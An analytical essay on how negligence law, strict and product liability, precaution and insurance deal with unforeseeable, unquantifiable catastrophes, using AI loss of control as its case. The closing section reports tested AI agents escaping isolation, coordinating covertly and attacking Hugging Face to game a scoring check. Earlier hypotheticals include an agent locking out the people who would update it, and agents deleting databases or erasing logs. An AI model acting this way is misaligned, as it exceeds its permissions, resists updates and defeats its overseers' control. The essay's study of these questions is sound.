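# How law, research review and insurance treat catastrophic harms that cannot be foreseen in detail or quantified

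## Risks without a known course or a known probability

Societies have several institutions for dealing with dangerous activities. Tort law lets people who have been wrongfully injured sue for compensation, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to take care beforehand. Precautionary regulation restricts an activity before it has hurt anyone, on the principle that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious harm. In research ethics review, a committee approves, changes or refuses a study before it begins. Insurers set a price for a possible loss in advance and pay for it if it happens.

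Courts, regulators, ethics committees and insurers have long experience of house fires, car crashes and the side effects of drugs, where past cases show what to expect. They have more trouble with a harm that has never happened, whose course nobody can describe and whose probability nobody can estimate. A court may find that the defendant could not have foreseen it. A regulator may find too little scientific evidence for it, an ethics committee may decide that it is outside its remit, and an insurer may be unable to set a premium. In *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, the American legal scholar Daniel Farber (2022) gives runaway AI, climate tipping points and pandemics from novel viruses as examples, and warns that leaving such events out can seriously skew an analysis.

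### Knight's distinction

The usual vocabulary for these problems goes back to the economist Frank Knight, who wanted to explain why businesses make profits. His *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) separates three ways of arriving at a probability. Anyone can calculate the chance of rolling a six with a perfect die without throwing it. The chance of a fire can't be calculated that way, but records of past fires show what share of buildings burn in a year. In the third kind of case, there is no valid way to sort events into classes and count them. Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory, a situation so unlike any other that there is no set of similar cases to consult. The manufacturer will still form an opinion, and may even express it as a fraction, but Knight thought it "fatally misleading" to treat that fraction as an objective probability.

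Knight proposed to reserve "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. The distinction matters because people can get rid of a measurable risk by pooling it. Some champagne bottles burst, but a producer who knows what proportion will burst can treat the loss as a fixed cost. Fire insurers do the same by pooling the losses of building owners who could not bear them alone. Economists now call the unmeasurable kind "Knightian uncertainty", and writers on regulation often say "deep uncertainty", meaning that no one can give a defensible probability.

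Knight did not think the line between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty was sharp. Nothing is wholly unique, so anyone who defines similarity loosely enough can always find a class of cases to count. This is a difficulty with AI, because someone who classes it with other new technologies can point out that earlier ones did not produce horrific harm. John Maynard Keynes, writing about the same problem, listed this habit of trusting the present as a guide to the future among the techniques "liable to collapse". Knight also conceded that for a single decision considered in isolation, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. He thought people seldom see their decisions that way, except when a whole fortune or a life is at stake. Pooling does not help with those decisions, because no later cases remain to make up the loss.

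### Not knowing how, and not knowing how likely

Knight's distinction is mainly about probability. How likely a harm is and how it would unfold are separate questions, and either can be known without the other. A life insurer can estimate how many of its forty-year-old customers will die next year without knowing how any of them will die. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example of the reverse from the American government's Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. In 2024 the program asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta, at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, in a wind of 5 to 10 miles per hour. The program described the attack in detail, including its map coordinates, but gave no probability for it.

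With advanced AI, neither the possible events nor their probabilities are known, and Carpenter and colleagues consider this worse than the problem Knight described. They compare it with drug regulation, where an official who worries that a new drug damages the liver already knows what liver damage looks like, what it costs and which laboratory tests detect it, but not how often it will occur at a given dose. An analyst of frontier AI cannot list the events whose probabilities need to be estimated.

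Carpenter and colleagues propose expanding the list of catastrophes that people have imagined. They sort catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those somebody has imagined but which have not happened, and those that have happened. One team would write detailed scenarios, which would move events out of the first group, and insurance underwriters working independently would then estimate the losses and probabilities. Carpenter and colleagues accept that this cannot eliminate the ambiguity. An underwriter's number for a scenario without precedent is also an estimate of Knight's third kind, however detailed the scenario. The exercise does offer a check on the habit of inferring future dangers only from past ones.

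Writers use different terms for not knowing what could happen and not knowing how likely it is. *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012) separates imperfect knowledge of future events from imperfect knowledge of their probabilities. *The fallacy of evidence based policy* (2016) borrows a longer list from Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science, in which "ignorance" means not knowing what we don't know and "indeterminacy" means that the causal chains are still open. In *'We simply do not know'*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses "Knightian uncertainty" for cases where people can list the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, and "ignorance" for cases where they do not know the kinds or magnitudes of harm they face. Knight also recognized such ignorance, briefly mentioning occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors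 of judgment.

An unknown course and an unknown probability cause problems in different settings. A life insurer needs to know how likely death is, but not how it will happen. A court that applies a foreseeability test usually considers whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have anticipated that general kind of harm, so a claim need not fail because the details were unforeseeable. The outcome then depends heavily on how general a description of the harm the court will accept.

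### Threshold tests and weighing

Foreseeability is one threshold test, a condition that a risk must meet before an institution will weigh it. Weighing a risk means comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would avert, multiplied by the probability of that harm.

Ignoring risks below a probability cutoff and weighing risks by expected cost can rank the same two risks in opposite order. Suppose an agency disregards anything less likely than one in a million. It would ignore a 1-in-2-million chance of losing 10 trillion dollars, which has an expected cost of 5 million dollars, but consider a 1-in-900,000 chance of losing a thousand dollars, which has an expected cost of about a tenth of a cent.

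Institutions still have good reason to set thresholds. People can imagine harms without limit, and an agency that had to weigh each one would have no time for other work. But under any threshold, an institution can ignore a real danger or act on an imaginary one, and a stricter threshold makes the second error less likely and the first more likely. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this problem an "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Policymakers may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

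Guarding against a danger that does not exist can do harm as well as waste money. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), Sunstein accepts that spending money to prevent a small chance of complete disaster can make sense. But he argues that precautions carry risks of their own, so a regulator who tried to be cautious about everything would have to forbid every option, including doing nothing. Experience does not reliably correct the mistake, because when a precaution is in place and the disaster does not come, nobody can easily tell whether the precaution worked or the danger was never there.

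### A worked example

Take a precaution that costs 50 million dollars and would remove the possibility of a 10-trillion-dollar loss. It pays for itself if the probability of the loss is greater than the cost divided by the loss:

50 million ÷ 10 trillion = 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000.

American courts use the Hand formula to decide whether a defendant was careless. It compares the cost of a precaution with the size of the harm multiplied by the reduction in its probability. If a precaution costs 1/200,000 as much as the disaster would and eliminates the risk, it breaks even when the probability of disaster is 1 in 200,000. If it only halves the probability, the break-even point doubles to 1 in 100,000. When informed people's estimates of the probability range from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100, they fall on both sides of either break-even point, so the formula doesn't settle whether the precaution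 is worth taking.

| Probability of the loss | Expected loss | Does a 50-million-dollar precaution pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | $100,000 | No, it costs 500 times too much |
| 1 in 1 million | $10 million | No |
| 1 in 200,000 | $50 million | Break-even |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 100 | $100 billion | Yes, 2,000 times over |

A range of estimates is sometimes enough to decide whether to adopt a rule. In one of Sunstein's examples, a rule costs 100 million dollars and has benefits of between 150 million and 5 billion. The regulator should adopt it, since even the lowest estimate exceeds the cost. The estimates in the table, however, fall on both sides of the break-even point, so somebody must decide how much to trust each one before the calculation can give an answer.

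Assigning weights to the competing estimates does not settle whether to buy the precaution, because the weights have no better foundation than the estimates themselves. If someone gives the 1-in-100 estimate even a 1-in-2,000 chance of being right, and otherwise assumes the lowest estimate, the arithmetic correctly favors buying the precaution, but the 1 in 2,000 is as poorly founded as the estimates. Treating every estimate as equally likely does not help either; Sunstein calls that principle essentially arbitrary. Weighting could also justify almost any expense, because the larger the loss somebody can imagine, the smaller the weight needed to justify spending money on it.

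The decision therefore depends on the rule for missing evidence. In court, that rule is the burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence is insufficient. If the people asking for the precaution must prove that the probability exceeds 1 in 200,000, they lose because the estimates vary too widely, and nobody pays the 50 million. If the developer must prove that the probability is lower, the developer loses on the same evidence.

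Some philosophers have proposed maximin, a decision rule that does not need probabilities. The chooser takes the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Stephen Gardiner, whose argument Sunstein reviews, imagines a choice between a gamble that either pays 100 dollars or gets you shot and one that either pays 50 dollars or gets you a slap on the wrist. If the odds are unknown, the second gamble looks wiser. Gardiner follows John Rawls in limiting the rule to situations where no reliable probabilities exist, the chooser cares little about the gains given up, and the rejected options have outcomes that one can hardly accept.

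A 50-million-dollar precaution against a 10-trillion-dollar loss fits those conditions fairly well, but giving up a whole technology does not. Sunstein objects that eliminating the worst cases of AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Gardiner also requires that the threat be credible. I think any rule of this kind needs that requirement, which brings back a threshold test, though without a numerical threshold.

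### Loss of control and its three sizes

Here, loss of control means an AI system acting outside the control of the people responsible for it, briefly or permanently. Many definitions are narrower. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", and Bengio and colleagues require that regaining it be extremely costly or impossible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines it more broadly, treating control as lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behavior.

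Accounts of how loss of control would happen vary just as much. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) collects several. In active versions, the system works against human control, while in passive versions people gradually stop exercising meaningful oversight. Some authors expect a quick and open takeover, while others expect weaknesses to build up slowly until something triggers the loss of control.

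Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find loss-of-control scenarios implausible, while others think human extinction is a plausible result. In February 2026, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, they judged that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at the level needed for loss of control. They describe the likelihood, nature and timing of loss of control as unusually ambiguous, so both its course and its probability are uncertain.

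Because the term covers so much, it helps to separate three sizes of event:

- A contained incident is harm that people stop. A coding agent that wipes a company's database after an instruction to change nothing is one example.
- A compensable disaster is large harm that courts can still redress. An AI system might lock administrators out of critical infrastructure, so that hospitals and ports slow to a crawl until engineers manage to take it offline.
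- An irreversible catastrophe is harm after which no redress is possible, because nobody is left to claim it or no institution is left to order it.

These sizes resemble the three degrees that Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Loss of Control Playbook*: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. Eight of the 12 were bounded and four ended in human extinction. None fell below about 1.4 billion dollars, the lower boundary they adapted from an American government threshold for events of national importance.

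The small number of usable scenarios is good evidence that no one has specified much about how these harms would unfold. The scenarios' positions on the graph are weaker evidence, because Stix and colleagues use the same dollar figure to rate both how severe a scenario is and how hard it would be to interrupt. Their graph therefore cannot show a harm that is modest but permanent, or vast but brief.

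That difference matters in law because compensation requires a living claimant, a working court and a defendant with money. A disaster can leave claimants and courts in place but cause more damage than everything the defendant owns could cover. Permanent harm also need not mean extinction. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates scenarios where regaining control is extremely costly from those where it is impossible, and notes that the latter could range from dystopias to the complete marginalization of humanity, with people still alive in them.

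The size of an event may not be clear while it is happening. Stix and colleagues warn that a scenario can cascade from one degree of loss of control to the next, and that it may be hard to say when control was lost.

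## The Wagon Mound cases and what a defendant must have foreseen

Most lawsuits over accidents are claims of negligence. The injured person must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Courts in common-law countries also refuse compensation for kinds of harm that a reasonable person would not have foreseen. Two leading decisions on foreseeability concern the same 1951 fire in Sydney Harbour. The Privy Council in London, which then heard final appeals from New South Wales, held in the first case that the fire was unforeseeable and in the second that a ship's engineer should have foreseen it.

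### The fire and the first judgment

In the early hours of 30 October 1951, the crew of the *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled a large quantity of furnace oil into the harbour while the ship was refuelling. The oil spread to a timber wharf about 600 feet away, where the ship-repair firm Morts Dock was using welding equipment to refit another vessel. The firm's works manager stopped the welding and asked the manager of the oil company whether it was safe to continue. The answer reassured him, and the welders went back to work. Two days later, molten metal fell from the wharf and set fire to a rag or some cotton waste on floating debris. The burning material lit the oil, and the flames severely damaged the wharf.

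Morts Dock sued Overseas Tankship, the company that had chartered the *Wagon Mound*, and won in the Australian courts. Those courts followed *Polemis*, a 1921 English case in which dockworkers had knocked a board into a ship's hold. The board struck a spark that ignited petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. Although nobody could have anticipated the spark, the English judges made the charterers pay because the fire was a direct result of carelessness.

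In *Overseas Tankship v. Morts Dock & Engineering Co., Ltd* (1961), the Privy Council abandoned the *Polemis* rule. The judges thought it unjust that a person whose slight carelessness does some trivial, foreseeable damage should have to pay for every other direct consequence, however grave. They held that a defendant should be liable only for damage "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen". After hearing a scientist's evidence, the trial judge had found that Overseas Tankship could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn when spread on water. Morts Dock had argued at the trial that the spill must have been petrol, since furnace oil would not have caught fire. The oil had also congealed on the firm's slipways, but the judges held that this minor damage could not support a claim for the fire, so the negligence claim failed.

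### The second judgment

The owners of two ships damaged in the fire also sued, and a different trial judge heard different evidence. H2O's *Wagon Mound No. 2*, a page in an online casebook, lists his findings. The *Wagon Mound*'s officers would have regarded furnace oil as very difficult to ignite on water. If they had thought about fire at all, they would have considered it possible, but only in very exceptional circumstances. The judge concluded that the damage was not reasonably foreseeable and rejected the negligence claim. The Privy Council reversed him in 1966 in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty*, which appears in the 1967 law reports.

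Lord Reid, who gave the judgment, explained that the evidence had changed because Morts Dock had a good reason not to prove that the oil could burn. If the ship's engineer should have known it, so should the works manager who let the welding resume, and in New South Wales at that time a plaintiff whose own carelessness had contributed to the accident recovered nothing. The shipowners had done no welding, so they could argue that the oil was known to burn without endangering their own claim.

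Lord Reid thought the trial judge was wrong to treat a remote possibility as an unforeseeable one. People may ignore a risk that a reasonable person would dismiss as far-fetched, but they may neglect a small, real risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it. Overseas Tankship had no such reason. In the passage reproduced in e-lawresources' *The Wagon Mound No.2*, Lord Reid says that the engineer ought to have known that this kind of oil could ignite on water, and probably that it had done so before. A vigilant engineer would have noticed the spill early and stopped it. Discharging the oil was also a criminal offence, and stopping it would have saved money because the fuel was expensive.

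Lord Reid contrasted this with *Bolton v Stone* (1951), in which a cricket ball flew out of a ground and hit a woman in the road. Players had hit balls that far only a handful of times in about thirty years, and the club could have removed the risk only by building a much higher fence or giving up cricket there. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the club was not liable.

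The second *Wagon Mound* rule matters for unlikely disasters because a claimant can win without showing that the disaster was probable, or how probable it was. Suppose an AI developer could remove the chance of a 10-trillion-dollar loss by spending 10,000 dollars on access keys that expire. The keys are worth buying if the probability of the loss is above one in a billion. If informed estimates run from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100, all of them are above that threshold, and the court need not choose among them. The rule helps a claimant much less if the argument is that the developer should have delayed a product for a year, because that is closer to asking the club to give up cricket.

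The risk must still be real and not far-fetched. Earlier fires helped to prove that the risk in Sydney was real. For a kind of catastrophe that had never happened before, a claimant would have to rely on other evidence, such as test results, smaller incidents or the developer's published warnings.

### How broadly to describe the harm

Neither judgment explains how precisely a defendant must have foreseen the accident. The main authority on that is the House of Lords' decision in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole under a tent during a tea break, with lit paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked one of the lamps into the hole. Some of the paraffin vaporised and exploded, sending flames thirty feet into the air, and the boy fell in and was severely burned.

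The experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion, and the Scottish courts rejected the boy's claim for that reason. The Lords reversed them. Anyone could foresee that a child playing with a paraffin lamp might get burned, and an explosion was only an unusual way for that to happen. Lord Reid called the lamp a known source of danger that had caused harm in an unpredictable way. He added that a defendant is still liable for an injury much more severe than expected, as long as it is of the same kind.

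Nine months later, another claimant made the same argument and lost in the Court of Appeal, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963). A factory heated metal parts in a bath of molten cyanide at 800 degrees Celsius. Someone knocked the bath's asbestos-cement cover into the liquid. Nobody was alarmed, and two men moved closer to see where it had gone. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned several people, including a worker who had come to deliver a message. Factories in England and the United States had used such covers for more than twenty years. Only experiments after the accident showed that above 500 degrees the material gave off water, which turned to steam and threw the liquid out.

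The worker's lawyer pointed out that everyone knew the hot liquid could splash and burn people. He argued that the eruption was a bigger splash, just as the explosion in Edinburgh had been a more violent fire. The judges ruled against the worker because they considered a chemical eruption a different kind of accident. One of them, Lord Pearce, had also sat on the Edinburgh case, where he found for the boy.

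The cases are easier to reconcile if the important question is whether people already knew that the object was dangerous, as they did with the lamp but not the cover. But the danger of hot cyanide was as well known as that of burning paraffin, so the worker would probably have won if the judges had described his accident as broadly as the Lords described the boy's.

In *Jolley v Sutton*, two levels of court described the same accident differently. According to the Law Gazette's *Tort*, a local council knew about a rotten boat that had lain beside a block of flats for over two years, and had planned to remove it but never did. Two boys aged 13 and 14 propped it up with a car jack to repair it. It fell on the older boy and left him paraplegic. The trial judge awarded him £621,710, according to the Litigation Letter's *Children's Mischief is Foreseeable*.

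The Court of Appeal overturned the award. *Regina v London Borough of Sutton, ex parte Jolley* quotes Lord Woolf, who could not see how anyone would have foreseen an accident to boys working under a propped-up boat. The House of Lords restored the award in 2000. e-lawresources' *Jolley v Sutton* quotes the Lords' broader description, that children would "meddle with the boat at the risk of some physical injury".

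| Accident | Narrow description | Broad description | Who won in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp falls into a manhole | Explosion of paraffin vapour | Burns from a paraffin lamp | The boy |
| Cover slides into molten cyanide | Chemical eruption under the surface | Burns from hot liquid leaving the bath | The factory |
| Boat falls off a car jack | Crushing under a propped-up boat | Injury from meddling with an abandoned boat | The boy |

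All three claimants would lose on the narrow description and win on the broad one. No rule determines which description a judge should choose. In *Jolley v Sutton London Borough Council*, Lord Steyn said only that the answer requires intense focus on the circumstances of each case. The Lords added that the council gained nothing by leaving the boat there and should have removed it anyway, so it was liable even for an injury that was not particularly likely. This reasoning recalls the second *Wagon Mound* case, which *Jolley* summarizes.

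A court would face the same choice after an AI accident. An AI agent that schedules operations for a hospital group might learn that a software update will interrupt its work. It might then change the passwords of the people who could install the update, locking surgeons out of patient records. Probably no one at the developer would have thought of that chain of events. But if the court described the harm as an AI agent taking actions that nobody authorised, the developer could hardly deny having foreseen it.

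### The Hand formula without a probability

The Hand formula also comes from an accident in a harbour. In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York, hit a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The man in charge of the barge had been ashore for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner was careless not to take those precautions if B was less than P times L.

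Hand never put numbers into the formula. He noted that the harbour was crowded in wartime and that the January days were short, and decided that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours. Two years later, in *Moisan v. Loftus*, he admitted that only the cost of care could be put into figures, and often not even that. In his experience, statistics on the probability of a particular accident were never available.

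Courts therefore seldom calculate anything. The claimant names a precaution the defendant did not take, and the judge or jury decides whether a reasonable person would have taken it, considering how serious the danger looked at the time and how much trouble the precaution would have been. They also consider what others in the industry do, but this does not settle the matter. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held the owner of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though few tug owners supplied them. An AI developer that skipped a test might likewise be liable even if its competitors skipped it too.

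Not knowing the probability of harm matters little if the precaution is cheap. But a claimant who argues that the defendant should have taken an expensive precaution has to persuade the court that the danger justified the expense, and loses if the evidence is too weak.

### Foreseeability in American law and in strict liability

American courts often describe the limits of liability in terms of risk. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the law called "Restatements", which state courts can adopt. Its *Restatement (Third) of Torts* limits a defendant's liability to "harms that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". In one of its examples, a man hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. He was careless because she might have shot somebody. The broken toe did not result from that risk,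 so he is not liable for it.

For AI, this standard ties the scope of a developer's liability to the precaution it neglected. A developer that carelessly failed to check whether its agent could steal passwords would be liable for harm from stolen passwords, but not, on that ground, if the same agent gave a patient the wrong dose of a drug. A court still has to decide how broadly to describe the risk. It could say the missing test was meant to guard against stolen passwords, or against agents exceeding their permissions in any way.

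Under strict liability, the claimant would not have to prove carelessness. The Third Restatement applies it to an activity that creates a "foreseeable and highly significant risk" of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, provided that the activity is not in common use. Blasting with explosives is the standard example. Under the commentary to the previous Restatement, even a slight likelihood of harm could be enough if the potential harm was great, as with nuclear energy. Training the most powerful AI models might qualify, since few companies do it and none can guarantee the result, but using a chatbot is far too common to qualify. The claimant would still have to prove that the risk was foreseeable.

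English judges made a similar change to the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). The mill owner in that case had to pay when water from his reservoir flooded a neighbor's mine, even though nobody had proved that he was careless. The judges in the first *Wagon Mound* case expressly left the rule alone, but the House of Lords made foreseeability part of it in *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (decided in December 1993, reported in 1994).

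A tannery had spilled small amounts of a chlorinated solvent on its floor for years. The solvent seeped into the chalk below and travelled more than a mile to a borehole that supplied drinking water. When new European standards made the water unfit to supply, the water company had to spend about a million pounds replacing the borehole. Lord Goff reasoned that the second *Wagon Mound* case had already required foreseeability in nuisance, the tort of interfering with a neighbor's land or a public right, and that the rule in *Rylands* should require it too. The tannery's managers might have foreseen that fumes from a big spill would make someone faint, but they could not have foreseen a polluted borehole more than a mile away, so the tannery paid nothing.

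Lord Goff thought that Parliament, not the courts, should generally impose strict liability for especially dangerous operations. The House of Lords had also declined to create such a rule in *Read v Lyons* [1947], which Lord Justice Diplock cited in the Court of Appeal when he rejected the trial judge's reasoning about the cyanide bath. A claimant in England is therefore less likely than an American one to persuade a judge to treat AI development like blasting.

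### Defects that nobody could have discovered

European product liability law does not require proof of carelessness either, but it has a defence for defects that science could not yet detect. The current version, Directive 2024/2853, covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge was "not such that the defectiveness could be discovered". The standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, regardless of what the manufacturer's own staff knew.

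Two interpretations of the older 1985 directive, which had nearly the same defence, suggest that AI developers will find it hard to use. In a 1997 case at the European Court of Justice, Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, whose role was to advise the judges, argued that a manufacturer can no longer call a danger unforeseeable once even an isolated opinion has drawn attention to it, because the state of knowledge is not the same as the majority view among scientists. Disagreement among experts about loss of control would then count against a developer if a minority had warned of the relevant defect.

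The other interpretation comes from the English High Court's decision in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001). Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions at a time when doctors knew that some blood carried the virus but could not tell which bags. Mr Justice Burton rejected the defence, holding that once the producer knew some of its products had the defect, it supplied them at its own risk, even if no test could find the bad ones. A developer that knows its training methods sometimes produce deceptive models, but cannot tell whether a particular model is deceptive, is in a similar position.

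The new directive also extends the defence's time frame. When a manufacturer keeps control of a product after selling it, for instance by updating it, scientific knowledge gained during that period also counts. Member states may keep existing rules that deny the defence altogether, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the old directive, and may introduce new ones for particular kinds of product. Victims of an AI defect that nobody had suspected, like the danger in the asbestos-cement cover, would still go uncompensated in countries that allow the defence.

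### Whether existing doctrine can cope with AI

In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) argues that tort law adapted to factories, cars and the internet and can adapt to AI without special rules. She divides AI risks into misuse, malfunctions and alignment failures, in which a system pursues goals other than the ones people gave it. She sees no great difficulty in applying foreseeability to misuse or malfunctions. Alignment failures are harder, because experts warn about them constantly but nobody can say which one will occur.

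Lior argues that courts should describe the harm broadly, because companies know that the alignment problem is inherent in the technology and sell that technology anyway. If courts demanded more precision, she says, companies could use the problem to avoid liability altogether. She notes that the Third Restatement leaves the level of generality to the "judgment and common sense" of whoever decides the facts, but concedes that it is unclear how courts will use that freedom.

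In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), Matthew Scherer was less confident. He described a program that analysed images of breast tumours and found that the surrounding tissue predicted patients' survival better than the cancer cells did, contrary to what pathologists had assumed. A system that can find solutions people would miss may also cause harm they would not foresee. Scherer worried that courts might excuse a system's designers by treating what it learned after they released it as a new cause of the harm.

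The English cases support Lior more than Scherer on this point. An AI system whose makers have published warnings about it is more like the Edinburgh lamp, a known danger that behaved unexpectedly, than the cover that factories had used safely for twenty years. Lior is less convincing when she cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that consumes the Earth to make paperclips as evidence that catastrophe is "certainly foreseeable". She calls the story science fiction in the same sentence, and a judge who accepted that a hospital's AI agent might exceed its permissions could still easily call the paperclip risk far-fetched.

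Even if the harm can be described broadly, the claimant must also prove carelessness. Gabriel Weil, another American law professor, points out that a claimant must name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm, and that courts do not count refusing to build the system as one. This is a bigger obstacle for claimants than foreseeability. A description such as "AI systems sometimes do things nobody authorised" may be enough to make an accident foreseeable, but it does not identify what the developer should have done differently.

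### The three sizes of loss of control

Foreseeability should rarely defeat a claim over a contained incident. Coding agents have already deleted company databases, and backups and restrictions on the agent's permissions are easy precautions, so the rule in the second *Wagon Mound* case favors the victim. The usual obstacles are that the customer may have signed a contract limiting the developer's liability, and that courts in many places refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses. A company with a wiped database also gets nothing under the European directive, which compensates only individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes.

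If people stop the system before it does damage, no one has a claim. In the first *Wagon Mound* case, the Privy Council said that "there can be no liability until the damage has been done". A near miss may be the best available evidence that a disaster is coming, but a victim can use it only after the disaster, to show that the developer had warning.

In a compensable disaster, such as an AI system locking administrators out of hospitals and ports, claimants would have more trouble proving the cause. They must show that carelessness more likely than not led to their injuries. In a Scottish case that the House of Lords discussed in *Hughes*, a man carrying a tea urn let it slip and scalded several children. Nobody established why, and one of the judges thought that this alone defeated the claim, since no one could decide whether what went wrong was foreseeable without knowing what it was.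 An AI system that erased its logs could leave its victims in the same position. Claimants would also have to show that the test the developer skipped would have caught the problem.

Some rules relax this requirement. Under the European directive, a court must presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Lior suggests dividing damages by market share when victims cannot tell which company's system harmed them. California's courts did this for DES, a drug that injured the daughters of women who had taken it decades earlier. American judges have rarely applied the approach to other products, partly because it assumes that every company sold the same product. AI models differ from one another far more than generic pills do.

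Winning in court may still not produce the money. The economist Steven Shavell analyzed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986): a company cannot pay out more than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent losses larger than its assets. Take the earlier example of a 50-million-dollar precaution against a 10-trillion-dollar loss, and suppose that the probability of the loss is 1 in 10,000. The expected loss is a billion dollars, so the precaution is well worth buying. But a developer with assets of 100 billion can lose no more than that:

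100 billion ÷ 10,000 = 10 million dollars.

If the developer considers only its own expected payments, it will not spend the 50 million on the precaution. The precaution is worth its cost to society when the probability of disaster exceeds 1 in 200,000, but it is worth it to the developer only above 1 in 2,000, a threshold a hundred times higher. This gap remains even if the court describes the harm broadly, finds the developer careless and traces every injury to its system.

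If an irreversible catastrophe leaves no one to sue or no court to hear the case, the developer can expect to pay nothing, however clearly its engineers foresaw what would happen. Weil has proposed making developers pay punitive damages for this risk in advance, when they are sued over a smaller accident. If people survive but permanently lose power to an AI system, judges might still be able to hear a case and award damages, but they could not enforce an order against the system or give people back control.

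## California v. OpenAI and loss of control as a foreseeable harm

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI because AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", but he sued for public nuisance and under California's Unfair Competition Law rather than for negligence, the claim in which foreseeability usually matters most. Both of the claims he chose let the state act without waiting for a victim to claim damages.

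### The break-in

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to measure how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later sent a small team to OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them took part in the attack, which began on 11 July and lasted roughly two and a half days by the state's count.

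Many of the agents had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat. The team concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how OpenAI's scoring program worked. The agents expected the program to read the record of their work and disqualify cheats, but as far as the team knows, OpenAI had never built that check.

By OpenAI's own account, nobody at the company noticed the attack in time to stop it, and it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. By then, activity had already fallen after many agents' runs ended on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why so many ended at once.

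METR's figures are good evidence of what the agents did, though they are approximate. The team had six days on the premises and handed much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. The figures are much weaker evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand, because the team did not examine earlier incidents in training. Bonta will have to prove what the staff knew from the company's records, and he accuses OpenAI of withholding them. His office served a subpoena on 30 September and alleges that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply", according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's description of what it received: public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

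### Public nuisance and orders to remove a danger

FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2025) defines a public nuisance as one that affects "an entire community or neighborhood, or any considerable number of persons". A defendant can create one by acting or by failing to act, according to the model jury instruction in Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 2020. Public Nuisance* (2025). The interference must be substantial, and jurors compare the seriousness of the harm with the social value of the defendant's conduct. Typical cases used to involve blocked roads or foul-smelling factories, but California does not require a connection to land. Social media companies conceded this before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) when school districts sued them.

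The leading modern case concerns lead paint. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Co* (2017, Justia), a trial court ordered three companies to pay 1.15 billion dollars into a fund to make homes in ten cities and counties safe. The Court of Appeal upheld most of the decision even though no statute had declared the paint in those homes unlawful. It excluded homes built after 1950 because the evidence did not connect the companies' conduct to the paint in them. Beveridge & Diamond's *California Lead Paint Decision Opens Door for Expanded Public Nuisance Suits* called it the first time a state appeals court had upheld such a ruling against paint manufacturers. Courts in several other states had rejected similar claims, so courts outside California may be less willing to accept Bonta's theory.

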